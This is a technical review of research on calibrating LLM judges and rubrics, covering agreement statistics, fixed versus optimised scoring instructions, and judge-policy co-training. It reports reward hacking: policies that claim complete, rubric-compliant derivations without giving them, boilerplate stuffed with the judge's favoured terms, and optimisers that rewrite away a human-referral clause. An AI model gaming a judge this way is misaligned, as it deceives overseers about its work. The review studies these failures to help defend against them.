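The loop needs a measure of agreement, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is a common choice. Suppose people grade 100 ibuprofen answers and pass 50 of them. The judge grades the same answers before and after its instructions change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and humans pass | 40 | 45 |
| Judge and humans fail | 30 | 40 |
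| Judge passes, humans fail | 20 | 10 |
| Judge fails, humans pass | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Before the change, the judge passes 60 answers. If it passed 60% at random, it would agree with the humans on a pass 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and on a fail 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. After the change, the judge passes 55 answers. Chance agreement is still 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.50, and kappa rises to (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

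The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 of the 100 answers deserved a pass, a judge that passed everything would agree with the humans 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses a judge to reward steps of reasoning, the judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 55% of the items by chance.

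The rise in the example is larger than many real ones. Kappa for the judge that Minder and colleagues calibrated rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Kappa is also imprecise when calculated from few examples. With 100 answers, the 95% margin of error around a kappa of 0.70 is about ±0.14, so an edit that raises kappa by 0.03 may have had no real effect.

Kappa doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. In the example, the optimised judge makes 10 wrong passes and 5 wrong fails. If those numbers were swapped, kappa would still be 0.70, but the judge would be safer to train against, because a wrong pass rewards the policy for a bad answer. A developer who wants to prevent reward hacking therefore needs the rate of wrong passes as well as kappa.

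### Calibration on code changes

Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, tested a loop of this kind at Meta, where judges review code changes written by AI agents. The labels record whether the code passed its tests, or whether engineers merged or abandoned it. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the cases where the judge disagreed with the labels and proposes edits to the judge's prompt.

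The method adds several safeguards to the basic loop. Every new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one. Otherwise, correcting one wrong pass after another could leave a judge that rejects everything. A cap on the prompt's length limits how many special rules it can accumulate. The final prompt is chosen using a separate validation split, and the loop runs for at most five rounds.

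The first experiment used tasks with hidden tests, so the labels were reliable. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's code with the code that engineers had actually adopted. One version of the judge scored five weighted checks and another gave a simple pass or fail. Both then graded 85 new tasks, of which the agent had failed 13. Shahidi and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, a close relative of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the average of the judge's and the labels' pass rates. (In the ibuprofen example, π would be 0.39 before the change instead of 0.40.)

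| Judge | Share of failures caught | Share of "fail" verdicts that were right | Share of good code passed | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted checks, before | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Weighted checks, after | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Pass or fail, before | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Pass or fail, after | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The judge with weighted checks improved in every respect. Moving the score needed for a pass would be easier but less effective, since even the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, raised π only to 0.42. The pass-or-fail judge caught almost twice as many failures but also rejected more good code.

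Better instructions can't help if the judge lacks the evidence it needs. When Shahidi and colleagues removed the engineers' code from the judge's input, calibration reached a π of only 0.35 on the validation tasks and the judge caught 5 of 13 failures. They gave a second model, the teacher, the same material and the true outcome, and had it abstain whenever it couldn't explain the outcome. It abstained on 12 of the 13 failures. Two teams of engineers who didn't know the outcomes then reviewed 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained. One team missed 23 and the other missed 22. The faults showed up only in the hidden tests.

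The teacher can also remove unreliable labels before calibration. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the merge-or-abandon labels, this filtering reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. But the teacher kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes mislabelled "merged". The filter tends to keep wrongly positive labels, and a judge fitted to them would learn to be lenient.

In a second experiment, Shahidi and colleagues recalibrated the judge of an agent that makes code run faster. On 17 new changes, π rose from 0.16 to 0.51, although the 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.00 to 0.74. In a larger sample of 43, which included changes used to select the prompt, the judge improved mainly on code that engineers had merged. It passed 18 of 20 merged changes, up from 12, but rejected just 12 of 23 abandoned changes, up from 11. Engineers abandon code for reasons besides quality, so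 the judge may have been right to pass some of the other 11. Still, the result is little evidence that it would catch an agent that produces plausible bad code.

The gains also depended on the kind of code. On 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, the recalibrated judge did far worse than its predecessor, with a π of −0.02 compared with 0.50. Corsi and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in student marking. The best quadratic weighted kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge but 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan University, and no prompt or model was best everywhere. Choosing a separate prompt for each university didn't solve the problem, because the calibration sets were so small that the choice of best prompt was unstable. Even within one setting, a change in the applied standard can go undetected if no validation example reveals it.

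Shahidi and colleagues optimise the judge's whole prompt and describe no rule against changing the criteria. Their results are good evidence that a calibration loop can work when the labels are reliable, but they don't show how much of the gain would remain if the rubric were fixed.

### Optimising the rubric's own text

Acharya and colleagues apply a similar method to the rubric. Their optimiser divides a prompt into blocks. A language model comments on what works and what fails in each block and proposes edits. The search then keeps the best candidates, along with one derived from a different parent prompt where possible. They tested the method on a judge that rates chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness and verbosity. Averaged over six judge models, Spearman's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.555 to 0.674, where 1 means that two rankings match and 0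 means that they are unrelated. However, these figures come from the same 400 examples that the search used to choose the winning prompt, so the improvement on new answers may be smaller.

The optimiser needed to read the judge's mistakes to improve the rubric. When it wrote up to 15 new rubrics without any feedback and kept the best, the average correlation was between 0.476 and 0.546, below that of the original rubric.

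One successful edit marked verbosity and complexity of language as "descriptive only" and barred the judge from reducing the overall score because of low scores on them. This is a reasonable reading of the human ratings, but it changes what counts as a good answer. The equivalent edit to the ibuprofen rubric would remove the 2 points for brevity. Such an edit is an improvement here because the human ratings are the standard, but if the written rubric were the standard, the optimiser would have changed the standard itself.

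The same system can freeze a block, so the search contains no alternative versions of it. Acharya and colleagues tested whether this is necessary, using a sentiment-classification prompt rather than a judge's prompt. One clause told the model to refer any text containing "film" or "movie" to a human reviewer. The optimiser's score gave no credit for these referrals, so obeying the clause lowered the score. When the optimiser could edit everything, it reworded or deleted the clause in 98.2% of the candidate prompts. With an added instruction not to edit the clause, the optimiser never deleted it but still reworded it in 72.8% of candidates.

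Freezing kept the clause's text unchanged in every candidate prompt, but the model followed the clause in only 66.8% of the relevant test cases after optimisation, down from 96.5% before. The most likely explanation is that edits elsewhere in the prompt partly overrode it. The test was deliberately harsh, because following the clause lowered the score. When people assign labels using the rubric, following it should raise a judge's score. That would weaken the pressure to override the rubric, though the pressure would return wherever the labels depart from the written criteria. A developer who freezes a rubric therefore still has to check whether the judge follows it.

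### Optimisation that did not help

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that the simplest method, giving the judge the rubric, task and scale in a single prompt, was usually the best. The report compared this with several more complex methods, including MIPROv2, an optimiser in the software framework DSPy that automatically searches over instructions and worked examples. Five models graded four sets of responses that experts had already scored. The table gives the range of errors across the models, where an error is the average distance from the experts' score on a scale normalised to run from 0 to 1.

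| Responses | Single prompt with the rubric | DSPy |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.119–0.136 | 0.137–0.333 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098–0.146 | 0.116–0.469 |
| Answers about biology techniques | 0.120–0.263 | 0.122–0.283 |
| Records of agents ordering DNA | 0.038–0.105 | 0.188–0.198 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. In six of the 20 combinations of model and task, the two methods were within 0.02 of each other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better with DSPy on the biology answers. In others, the optimised prompts did much worse, with GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests rising from 0.098 to 0.469. On the DNA records, four of the five models had the same error under DSPy, 0.188, probably because the optimised prompts led them all to give the same scores.

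Dev and colleagues suspect overfitting, because DSPy never saw the experts' labels. To save expert time, they had GPT-4.1 write responses that deserved a particular score and had a second model, o4-mini, grade them. They kept only the responses on which the two models agreed, and an expert then checked for wrong labels. This set probably contains few borderline responses, where a judge most needs guidance. The study is therefore strong evidence against calibrating a judge on artificial examples but weaker evidence against using human verdicts. All five judges are also older models.

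Rewriting a rubric without feedback did not help on some tasks. Dev and colleagues had a model add detailed rules and examples to the original rubric, which raised every judge's error on harmful requests to at least 0.43.

Another way to avoid the cost of human labels is to look for disagreement between judges. If five judges interpret a clause differently, perhaps the clause is unclear and rewriting it will make them all more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea on news summaries, medical conversations and dialogues. They split each rubric into clauses, found those on which five recent models from three companies disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. They used no human labels to choose or edit the clauses. As a control, they made the same kind of edit to an equal number of other clauses.

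On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Editing the control clauses produced almost none of this gain, so choosing the disputed clauses made a difference. But the judges came no closer to the experts; their rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the medical conversations and dialogues, Han and Kim found no clear effect on agreement among the judges or with the experts.

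This could happen with the ibuprofen judge. Five judges might disagree over whether "hard on the stomach" counts as a warning of bleeding. An editor could resolve the disagreement by writing that any mention of stomach trouble is enough. The judges would then agree, even though they would all be wrong by the standard of the people who wrote the rubric. Disagreement between judges can show where a rubric is ambiguous, but a person has to decide which reading is correct.

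### A practitioner's account of failure

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes what happened when optimisation loops ran for months on contract analysis, compliance checks and code quality reviews. The report comes from one practitioner and covers single runs, one family of models and systems that outsiders cannot inspect. It is useful because it describes the failures in detail, which benchmark studies rarely do.

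One optimisation loop revised the prompt of an agent that flagged faulty contract clauses and explained what was wrong. A judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer and gave a lot of weight to certain technical terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with standard wording full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which looked like real progress from the score alone, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

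A second loop was meant to improve a judge that rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the judge's ratings matched the reference labels exactly, and their average error in points.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
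| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking the reasoning | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi spent four rounds rewriting the rubric and adding checks, without progress. Agreement then rose by 9.3 percentage points when Wahi changed only the output order, making the judge write its rationale before its score. This is consistent with keeping the rubric fixed, because output order is part of the scoring instructions. Wahi's explanation is that a judge can dilute or ignore advice in a rubric, but not a fixed output order.

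However, the test covered only 54 repositories, so the rise from 42.6% to 51.9% means five more exact matches, and only three more than with the original prompt. Wahi notes that repeating an unchanged evaluation usually moved the result by at most one case, so the gain may well be real, but a single run can't establish its size. Putting the reasons before the verdict doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. In Han and Kim's study, the official grading prompt for medical conversations requires an explanation first, yet it produced less agreement with physicians than any other prompt they tried. That prompt also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

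The same judge overfitted its calibration set. It matched the labels on 80% of a 15-repository subset during tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54 repositories. If the subset was part of the 54 and its verdicts stayed the same, the judge matched the labels on 12 of those 15 repositories and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the labels came from two sources. Senior engineers scored 15 repositories, apparently the same ones, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the remaining 39. For those 39, the judge's "accuracy" is its agreement with another model.

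Errors in the labels or the surrounding software also caused the optimiser to choose bad prompts. In one case, a data-processing bug reversed the label on a contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The optimiser then removed the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt so that its verdicts would match the wrong label. In another case, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could not read the judge's replies and silently recorded every rating as 3. Because most human scores were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder prompt.

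Wahi responded with deterministic gates, checks that a program applies the same way every time. One program limits the number of edits and new examples in each round, searches for instructions that would send the agent to read files, and confirms that the output still has the required format. An LLM reviewer then assesses the edit, but it can't overrule a rejection by the program. If both accept, the system applies the edit and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the reviewer had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

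These gates would catch the empty rubric, but probably not the trick with the technical terms. That edit was well-formed and raised the score, so only the reviewer could have rejected it, and the reviewer is another LLM judge. Held-out cases wouldn't help if the same judge graded them, because the technical terms would raise the score there too.

A large enough set of held-out cases can still show whether an edit merely memorises the training examples. In Wahi's largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, which suggests that the edit generalised. The other suites had either no held-out cases or only four to eight, few enough that a single verdict could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

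## Why might a fixed rubric make gaming harder, and has this been tested?

A judge's score can rise because the outputs got better or because the standard got easier. Fixing the rubric is meant to rule out an easier standard. With the score written as J(x, y, R, I), where x is the question, y the output, R the rubric and I the scoring instructions, the argument goes like this:

1. An optimiser changes the policy so that its outputs, y, score higher on J.
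2. If R or I may also change to raise J, the easiest change is a laxer standard. It raises the scores of many outputs at once and improves none of them.
3. Fixing R rules out laxer criteria and weights.
4. Choosing I by its agreement with reference labels, and not by the scores it produces, removes the incentive to make the scoring instructions laxer.
5. The score can then rise only if the outputs change.

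The two-sentence ibuprofen answer that warns of stomach bleeding scored 7 out of 10 because it left out when to see a doctor. Deleting that criterion from the rubric would raise its score to 7 out of 7. The answer would also get full marks under the unchanged rubric if the judge were instructed to assume that anyone warned of bleeding will know to see a doctor.

Changed outputs aren't necessarily better. Wang and colleagues split the score into true quality, bias and noise, and a policy can still search for outputs on which a fixed judge's bias is large. If the judge can change too, its bias can also grow on outputs that stay the same. The two restrictions are meant to prevent that extra growth, but they don't change the judge's existing bias.

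Fixing the rubric also has drawbacks. *CARE* (2026) argues that rubrics written before training can't account for the tricks that emerge during it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that fixed rubrics stop distinguishing between outputs as the policy improves.

### Selecting by score or by agreement

Developers can accidentally make a judge laxer by choosing its prompt based on the scores it gives. This can happen when someone tries several judge prompts and keeps the one with the best-looking training curve, or when an automated loop can edit both the policy's prompt and the judge's and keeps whatever raises the pass rate.

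Suppose people have labelled 100 outputs, 50 of them good and 50 bad, and a developer has two candidate sets of scoring instructions for the same rubric:

| | Instructions A | Instructions B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs passed | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Bad outputs passed | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Total passed | 95 | 55 |
| Verdicts that match the labels | 55 | 85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.10 | 0.70 |

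Selecting by score favours A, which passes 95 outputs to B's 55, even though A matches the labels on only 55 outputs and B matches them on 85. Selecting by agreement with the labels would favour B. The rubric is the same either way, so keeping it fixed doesn't prevent the wrong choice.

A policy gains less reward for improving when it is trained with A than with B. Under A, good outputs always pass and bad ones pass 90% of the time, so a policy that switches from bad outputs to good ones gains only 0.1 in average reward. Under B, good outputs pass 90% of the time and bad ones 20%, so the same switch gains 0.7.

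Agreement with reference scores isn't enough either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an optimiser chose judge prompts by their agreement with reference scores, and it selected one whose rubric had been replaced with a placeholder. A fixed rubric would have prevented that edit. Measuring agreement also catches only the mistakes that the labelled outputs reveal. If none of the 100 outputs announces a warning without giving one, the labels can't show whether the judge would wrongly give credit for the missing warning.

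### Comparable scores and responsibility for the standard

A fixed rubric should also make scores easier to compare over time. Suppose an optimiser raised the weight of brevity in the ibuprofen rubric from 2 points to 5. The same two-sentence answer would then score 10/13 instead of 7/10, or 0.77 instead of 0.70. Anyone comparing this month's average with last month's would see an improvement even if the answers hadn't changed.

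However, fixing the rubric doesn't make scores comparable if the scoring instructions change. Switching from instructions A to instructions B cuts the pass rate on the same 100 outputs from 95% to 55%. A developer who changes the instructions therefore has to regrade old outputs before comparing them with new ones. With a fixed rubric, both sets of verdicts are at least attempts to apply the same written standard.

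Another claimed benefit of a fixed rubric is that people remain responsible for the standard. Someone decided that a warning about bleeding is worth more than brevity, and a doctor can ask that person why. If an optimiser sets the weights, it may have chosen them only because they raised the score on a small validation set. People can still review the optimiser's edits, but they are then approving the standard instead of setting it, and they can easily approve an edit because it improves the score.

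### When the judge learns from the policy

Some experiments let the judge change alongside the policy. They show what can happen when a judge isn't fixed and what helps keep it accurate, though they don't separate a rubric from scoring instructions.

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a world small enough to measure exactly. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from a vocabulary of eight, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The policy and the judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts out partly accurate. Because Sarr can list every output, he can calculate the policy's average true quality and the judge's rank correlation with true quality without sampling error.

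In the baseline, the judge keeps training on the policy's outputs while the policy trains on the judge's scores. True quality rose in the first iteration and then barely changed, but the judge's scores kept rising. By the third iteration, the policy was producing almost the same output every time, so the judge was training on an increasingly narrow range of examples.

Sarr then varied how the judge changed:

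| Condition | What happens to the judge | Policy's true quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Trains after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | Never changes after its initial training | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Slower updates | Trains once for every ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slower updates with correction | As above, with periodic correction from a small labelled sample | 1.977 | 0.715 |
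| Continuous correction | Has direct access to true quality during training | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Freezing the judge preserved its accuracy but hardly improved the policy. A frozen judge that is only partly right still leads the policy to outputs that the judge overrates. The best policy came from the continuously corrected judge, which Sarr treats as an upper limit because real developers can't observe true quality. These results are better evidence for keeping a judge close to trusted labels than for keeping it fixed.

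The gain from slower updates is harder to interpret. One of the five baseline runs ended far below the others and pulled down the average. Averaging several judges' scores avoided this bad run without improving the best results, and raised mean quality to 1.747. About half of the gain from slower updates may therefore come from avoiding bad runs. Sarr also tried several settings for each method and reports the best. The experiment contains no language, so it has no text that a judge could misread or rubric that could be held fixed.

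### Replacing the judge only when labels favour it

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) allow the judge to change only at set points. Their system improves agents that write code, research papers or mathematical proofs by having a language model edit the agents' programs and prompts. It divides the search into epochs, and one frozen judge grades every agent during each epoch. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges and tests them on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as proofs with human grades. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current judge only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on that set beats the current judge's.

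After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It regrades saved outputs with the new evaluator when it needs their scores, because agents can't be compared using a mix of old and new scores.

The accuracy estimates are imprecise, so a new evaluator can still be slightly less accurate than the one it replaces. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy on the labelled set, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the old one. With η = 0.02, a new evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.80 could score slightly higher than an old one with a true accuracy of just under 0.84. This bound applies only to the labelled set, not to new kinds of output that agents produce later.

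The system selects judges by agreement, and it keeps the labelled examples, the scoring code and the program that runs the search fixed. The rubric can change, and the proof grader wrote its own list of milestones for awarding marks.

Iacob and colleagues' system is the one exception to selection by agreement alone. They found that the reviewer developed by their baseline system accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. In their own system, they therefore rewarded reviewers both for matching the labels and for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier, replaced reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates but was less accurate on the labelled set than the more lenient baseline reviewer. The added reward treats all of those previously accepted papers as bad, so if some were good, it taught the reviewer to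 reject good work.

The evolving system generally beat the baseline, which kept its evaluators frozen. At a similar search cost, a panel of four LLM reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from its writer and 21.8% of those from the baseline's. One member of the panel came from the evolving system, but acceptance also rose from 12% to 43% with a reviewer from an earlier project. With another outside reviewer, it rose only from 1% to 2%. No human graded these papers, so the writer may have learned to please LLM reviewers in general.

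The results on coding tasks are better evidence of real improvement because hidden tests decide them, not an LLM judge. The evolving system passed 82.1% and the baseline 75.0%. But the evolving system also got additional feedback from an LLM code reviewer, so the gain may come from having a reviewer at all rather than from letting it change.

### Updating the judge without labels

In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) go further with a system that rewrites its own judge's standard without using labels for the edits. The system pairs a solver, which does the tasks, with a grader, which returns a score and a critique. A coding agent rewrites the grader's prompt in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones. The rubric changes while the language models, tools and task environments stay fixed. The grader usually starts with an empty prompt and develops its own way of building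 a rubric for each task. A small labelled validation set determines only when to stop and which versions of the two prompts to keep.

This arrangement seems risky if the argument for fixed rubrics is right, because no written standard constrains the grader. But the agent isn't rewarded for raising the grader's scores, so it has no direct incentive to make the grader lax. It is instructed to compare the grader's report with the actual work and improve how the grader checks evidence and distinguishes between outputs, though its own judgement could still be wrong.

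The grader did become more accurate on some tests. In 78 pairs of answers to financial questions, the worse answer always had more citations, so a grader that favoured citations would choose wrongly. On these pairs, the grader's agreement with the benchmark's preferences rose from 67.9% to 75.0%. It rose from 68.4% to 78.5% on pairs of professional spreadsheets in which the worse one looked more complete, and by less than one percentage point on two other sets.

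It's less clear that the solver improved because the grader evolved. Gao, Pal and colleagues also ran the prompt optimiser GEPA with two fixed graders: the initial one with its empty prompt, and the benchmark's own evaluator. They ran DUET with the benchmark's evaluator too. The table shows the solvers' final scores in per cent.

| Tasks | GEPA, initial grader | GEPA, benchmark's evaluator | DUET, benchmark's evaluator | DUET, evolving grader |
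|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 94.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| Customer service | 83.3 | 82.0 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Professional spreadsheets | 50.7 | 50.7 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 82.8 | 83.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

DUET with an evolving grader beat GEPA with the initial grader on all four sets of tasks. But DUET also matched or beat GEPA when both used the benchmark's fixed evaluator, so part of its lead comes from how it improves the solver. Replacing the fixed evaluator with an evolving grader changed DUET's scores by between −2.7 and +3.3 points. The scores for spreadsheet editing were equal, and the other three differences were slightly larger than the standard deviation across three runs. The evolving grader therefore did about as well as a trusted fixed one. This makes it useful where no trusted evaluator exists, but doesn't show that fixing a good judge is harmful.

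Another comparison comes close to the design with a frozen judge. On the financial questions, tuning the grader first, freezing it and then optimising the solver worked less well than updating the two in turn. However, tuning a grader on the outputs of an unchanging solver raised its agreement only from 67.9% to 68.8%, so the frozen grader was probably little better than the initial one. The tuning also used no labels to guide the edits. The result is a reason not to freeze a poorly calibrated judge, but it is weak evidence about freezing a good one.

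The final grader for financial questions also shows how responsibility for the standard can shift to an optimiser. Its prompt ranks accuracy above completeness and presentation, and defines each score from 0 to 10. The grader should deduct only a little for a figure if the answer attributes it to the right company filing, the filing's text is missing from the records, and the figure passes some plausibility checks. That may be sensible, but an investor might want a much larger deduction for an unconfirmed number. The optimiser wrote this rule, and the validation score alone doesn't show whether investors would agree with it.

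### Changing the instructions while keeping the criteria

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about scoring instructions. The study compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In one, the model learned to copy complete answers from a larger teacher model that had seen the rubric. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both versions then trained on scores from the same judge, Qwen3-32B, which was instructed to decide only whether each criterion was met, without explaining its answers.

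After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that had copied answers had learned to praise its own answers. Asked to derive a physics formula, it stated that the derivation was complete, at least 7,000 words long and in line with the rubric, but gave no derivation. The judge gave it full marks. A search for such self-praise flagged 75.2% of this model's answers, compared with 1.7% of the distilled model's.

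The researchers then regraded the flagged answers with the same judge model and weighted criteria, but new scoring instructions. The judge could no longer give credit for a mere claim of correctness or compliance, and had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A program removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer. The researchers did the same for another run, in which the model had learned to write outlines instead of answers. One such outline told the reader to "discuss the performance implications" of a procedure without discussing them.

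| Training run | Score with original instructions | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Copied answers, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Separate run that produced outlines | 0.677 | 0.362 |

The self-praising model's score fell by more than half, even though the answers and criteria stayed the same. Most of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the score to 0.422 before the program checked any quotations. The fixed rubric had therefore failed to prevent the hack, because the original instructions let the judge accept the policy's claims about what an answer contained without checking them.

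The distilled model's stable score is weaker evidence, because answers without suspicious phrases kept their original scores. The new instructions therefore applied to only 1.7% of its answers and could hardly have changed the average. Wang, Shi and colleagues didn't compare the new verdicts with human labels, so it is unclear whether the instructions are fair to honest answers. A judge can be too strict, so the case for optimising instructions depends on how well the judge agrees with human labels, not on how severe it is.

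The researchers trained every policy with rewards from the original instructions, not the new ones, and left stronger training judges to future work. Regrading finds a hack after the policy has learned it. Training with the stricter instructions might have prevented self-praise, or it might have taught the policy to include sentences that look good when quoted.

The original judge also gave full marks to every answer in 41.2% of the groups of eight used for training. GRPO and similar algorithms learn from differences within a group, so the rubric score provided no training signal in those groups. Stricter instructions could restore those differences, but this too would need a training run to confirm.

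### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same policy under three judges: one with a completely fixed prompt, one with a fixed rubric and optimised scoring instructions, and one with both optimised. The case for separating the rubric from the scoring instructions therefore still rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a fixed procedure with a changing one. An agent attempts each task several times, and an evaluator uses tools to inspect the results. Between rounds, a language model edits the agent's and the evaluator's instructions, while the task's requirements and the models' weights stay fixed. A reviewer model with fixed instructions then compares the old and new evaluators' reports twice, swapping their order the second time. The new evaluator replaces the old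 one only if the reviewer prefers its findings both times.

When the researchers stopped the evaluator from changing, the agent's pass rate was 35.4% instead of 37.0% on 600 office-automation tasks, and 47.1% instead of 49.5% on 97 banking tasks. These gaps are about the size of normal variation between runs. An agent with access to the benchmarks' true scores did better, with pass rates of 42.6% and 56.4%, but it also used a different search method. The evaluator's editable text included working rubrics as well as instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. Both sets of instructions also reset after every task, so a laxer standard had little time to develop.

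Other work varies the rubric instead. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), policies trained with changing rubrics scored 3.4 to 13.0 points higher on four writing and chat benchmarks than policies trained with static rubrics from a much larger model. The grader was GPT-4.1, which hadn't supplied the training signal. This is evidence that changing rubrics can produce better policies, but the comparison didn't include a fixed rubric with improving scoring instructions, and a static rubric with crude instructions may be a weak baseline.

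A direct test would start all three policies from the same model and give them the same questions, judge model and amount of training. The two arms with optimised prompts would use the same labels and the same number of edits. A fourth arm, in which the developer keeps whichever instructions produce the highest scores, would show how much of any benefit comes from selecting instructions by agreement.

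Yang and colleagues offer suitable measurements. They record the gap between the training judge's and the gold judge's scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the gold judge rejects. A rise in that share would reveal growing leniency even if the average score looked good. They also track the reward on the original training task, because a safeguard could shrink the gap just by slowing learning.

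The gold judge would have to apply the original rubric in every arm. If it used the edited rubric in the arm where the rubric can change, a relaxed standard would raise both judges' scores, and the gap between their scores would not show the change. People would also need to grade a sample of the final answers under the original rubric, because the training judge and the gold judge can make the same mistakes.

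## Can new instructions change the standard while the rubric stays the same?

Yes, because the scoring instructions settle what counts as meeting each criterion. Take the criterion "names the main risk of the medicine", worth 5 of the 10 points for an ibuprofen answer. Loose instructions might give credit for any mention of a risk, while strict ones might require the risk to be correct and specific. Suppose three answers are all brief and all say when to see a doctor, so they differ only in their warning:

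| Warning in the answer | Score under loose instructions | Score under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "It carries some serious risks." | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "The main danger is liver failure." | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "It can cause bleeding in the stomach." | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average drops from 1.0 to 0.67, though the rubric and the answers are unchanged. The people who wrote the criterion presumably meant the strict reading, but the word "names" allows the loose one. A hash of the rubric, like the one in RULERS, would match in both cases. Under the loose instructions, a policy could also earn full marks by giving the first warning every time.

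Instructions can change the standard by several routes:

| Route | Possible instruction | Effect on the ibuprofen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Mark a criterion as met if the answer covers at least half of it | "See a doctor", without saying when, earns 3 points |
| Doubtful cases | If unsure, mark the criterion as met | Vague warnings earn 5 points |
| Examples | A sample answer containing "hard on the stomach", marked as met | Similar wording earns 5 points |
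| Unequal attention | Check the medical content closely and brevity at a glance | Almost every answer earns the 2 points for brevity |
| Tie-breaking | If two answers score the same, prefer the shorter | Brevity counts for more than its 2 points |

If almost every answer earns the points for brevity, that criterion still has a weight of 2 in the rubric but no longer affects what the policy learns. Edits to the judge's instructions on an unrelated subject can also weaken a criterion. When Acharya and colleagues froze one clause of a prompt and optimised the rest, the model followed that clause less often.

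### How far a stricter prompt moves the scores

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured what happens when only the scoring prompt changes. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated about 1,500 chatbot answers and 1,500 summaries under two prompts. Both prompts used the same rating categories, but the second reserved the top rating for flawless work and told the judge to choose the lower score when undecided. The table shows how the ratings changed on a scale from 0 to 1.

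| Rating | Change in average | Correlation between old and new scores | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: helpfulness | −0.152 | 0.90 | 45.0% |
| Answers: correctness | −0.120 | 0.88 | 55.1% |
| Answers: coherence | −0.092 | 0.79 | 62.9% |
| Answers: complexity | −0.043 | 0.57 | 77.5% |
| Answers: verbosity | +0.025 | 0.60 | 71.0% |
| Summaries: overall | −0.230 | 0.84 | 26.2% |
| Summaries: accuracy | −0.097 | 0.89 | 65.7% |
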